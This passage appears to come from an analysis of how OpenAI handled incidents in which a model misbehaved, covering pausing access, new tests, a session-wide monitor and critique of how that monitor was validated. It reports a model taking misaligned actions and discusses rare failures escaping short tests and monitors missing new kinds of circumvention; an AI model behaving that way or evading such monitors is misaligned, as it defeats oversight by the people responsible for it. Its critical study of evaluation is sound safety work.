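A trick that rarely works will probably succeed if the model tries it often enough, and this alone can explain why short tests miss such behaviour. Deployment simulation with a single reply would miss it for the same reason.

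OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It reports that improving results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That would be evidence of predictive validity, but OpenAI gives no figures.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But engineers had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay couldn't test how well they would catch a new kind of failure. Later use is a better test, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It doesn't say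 how many sessions that covers, however, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.
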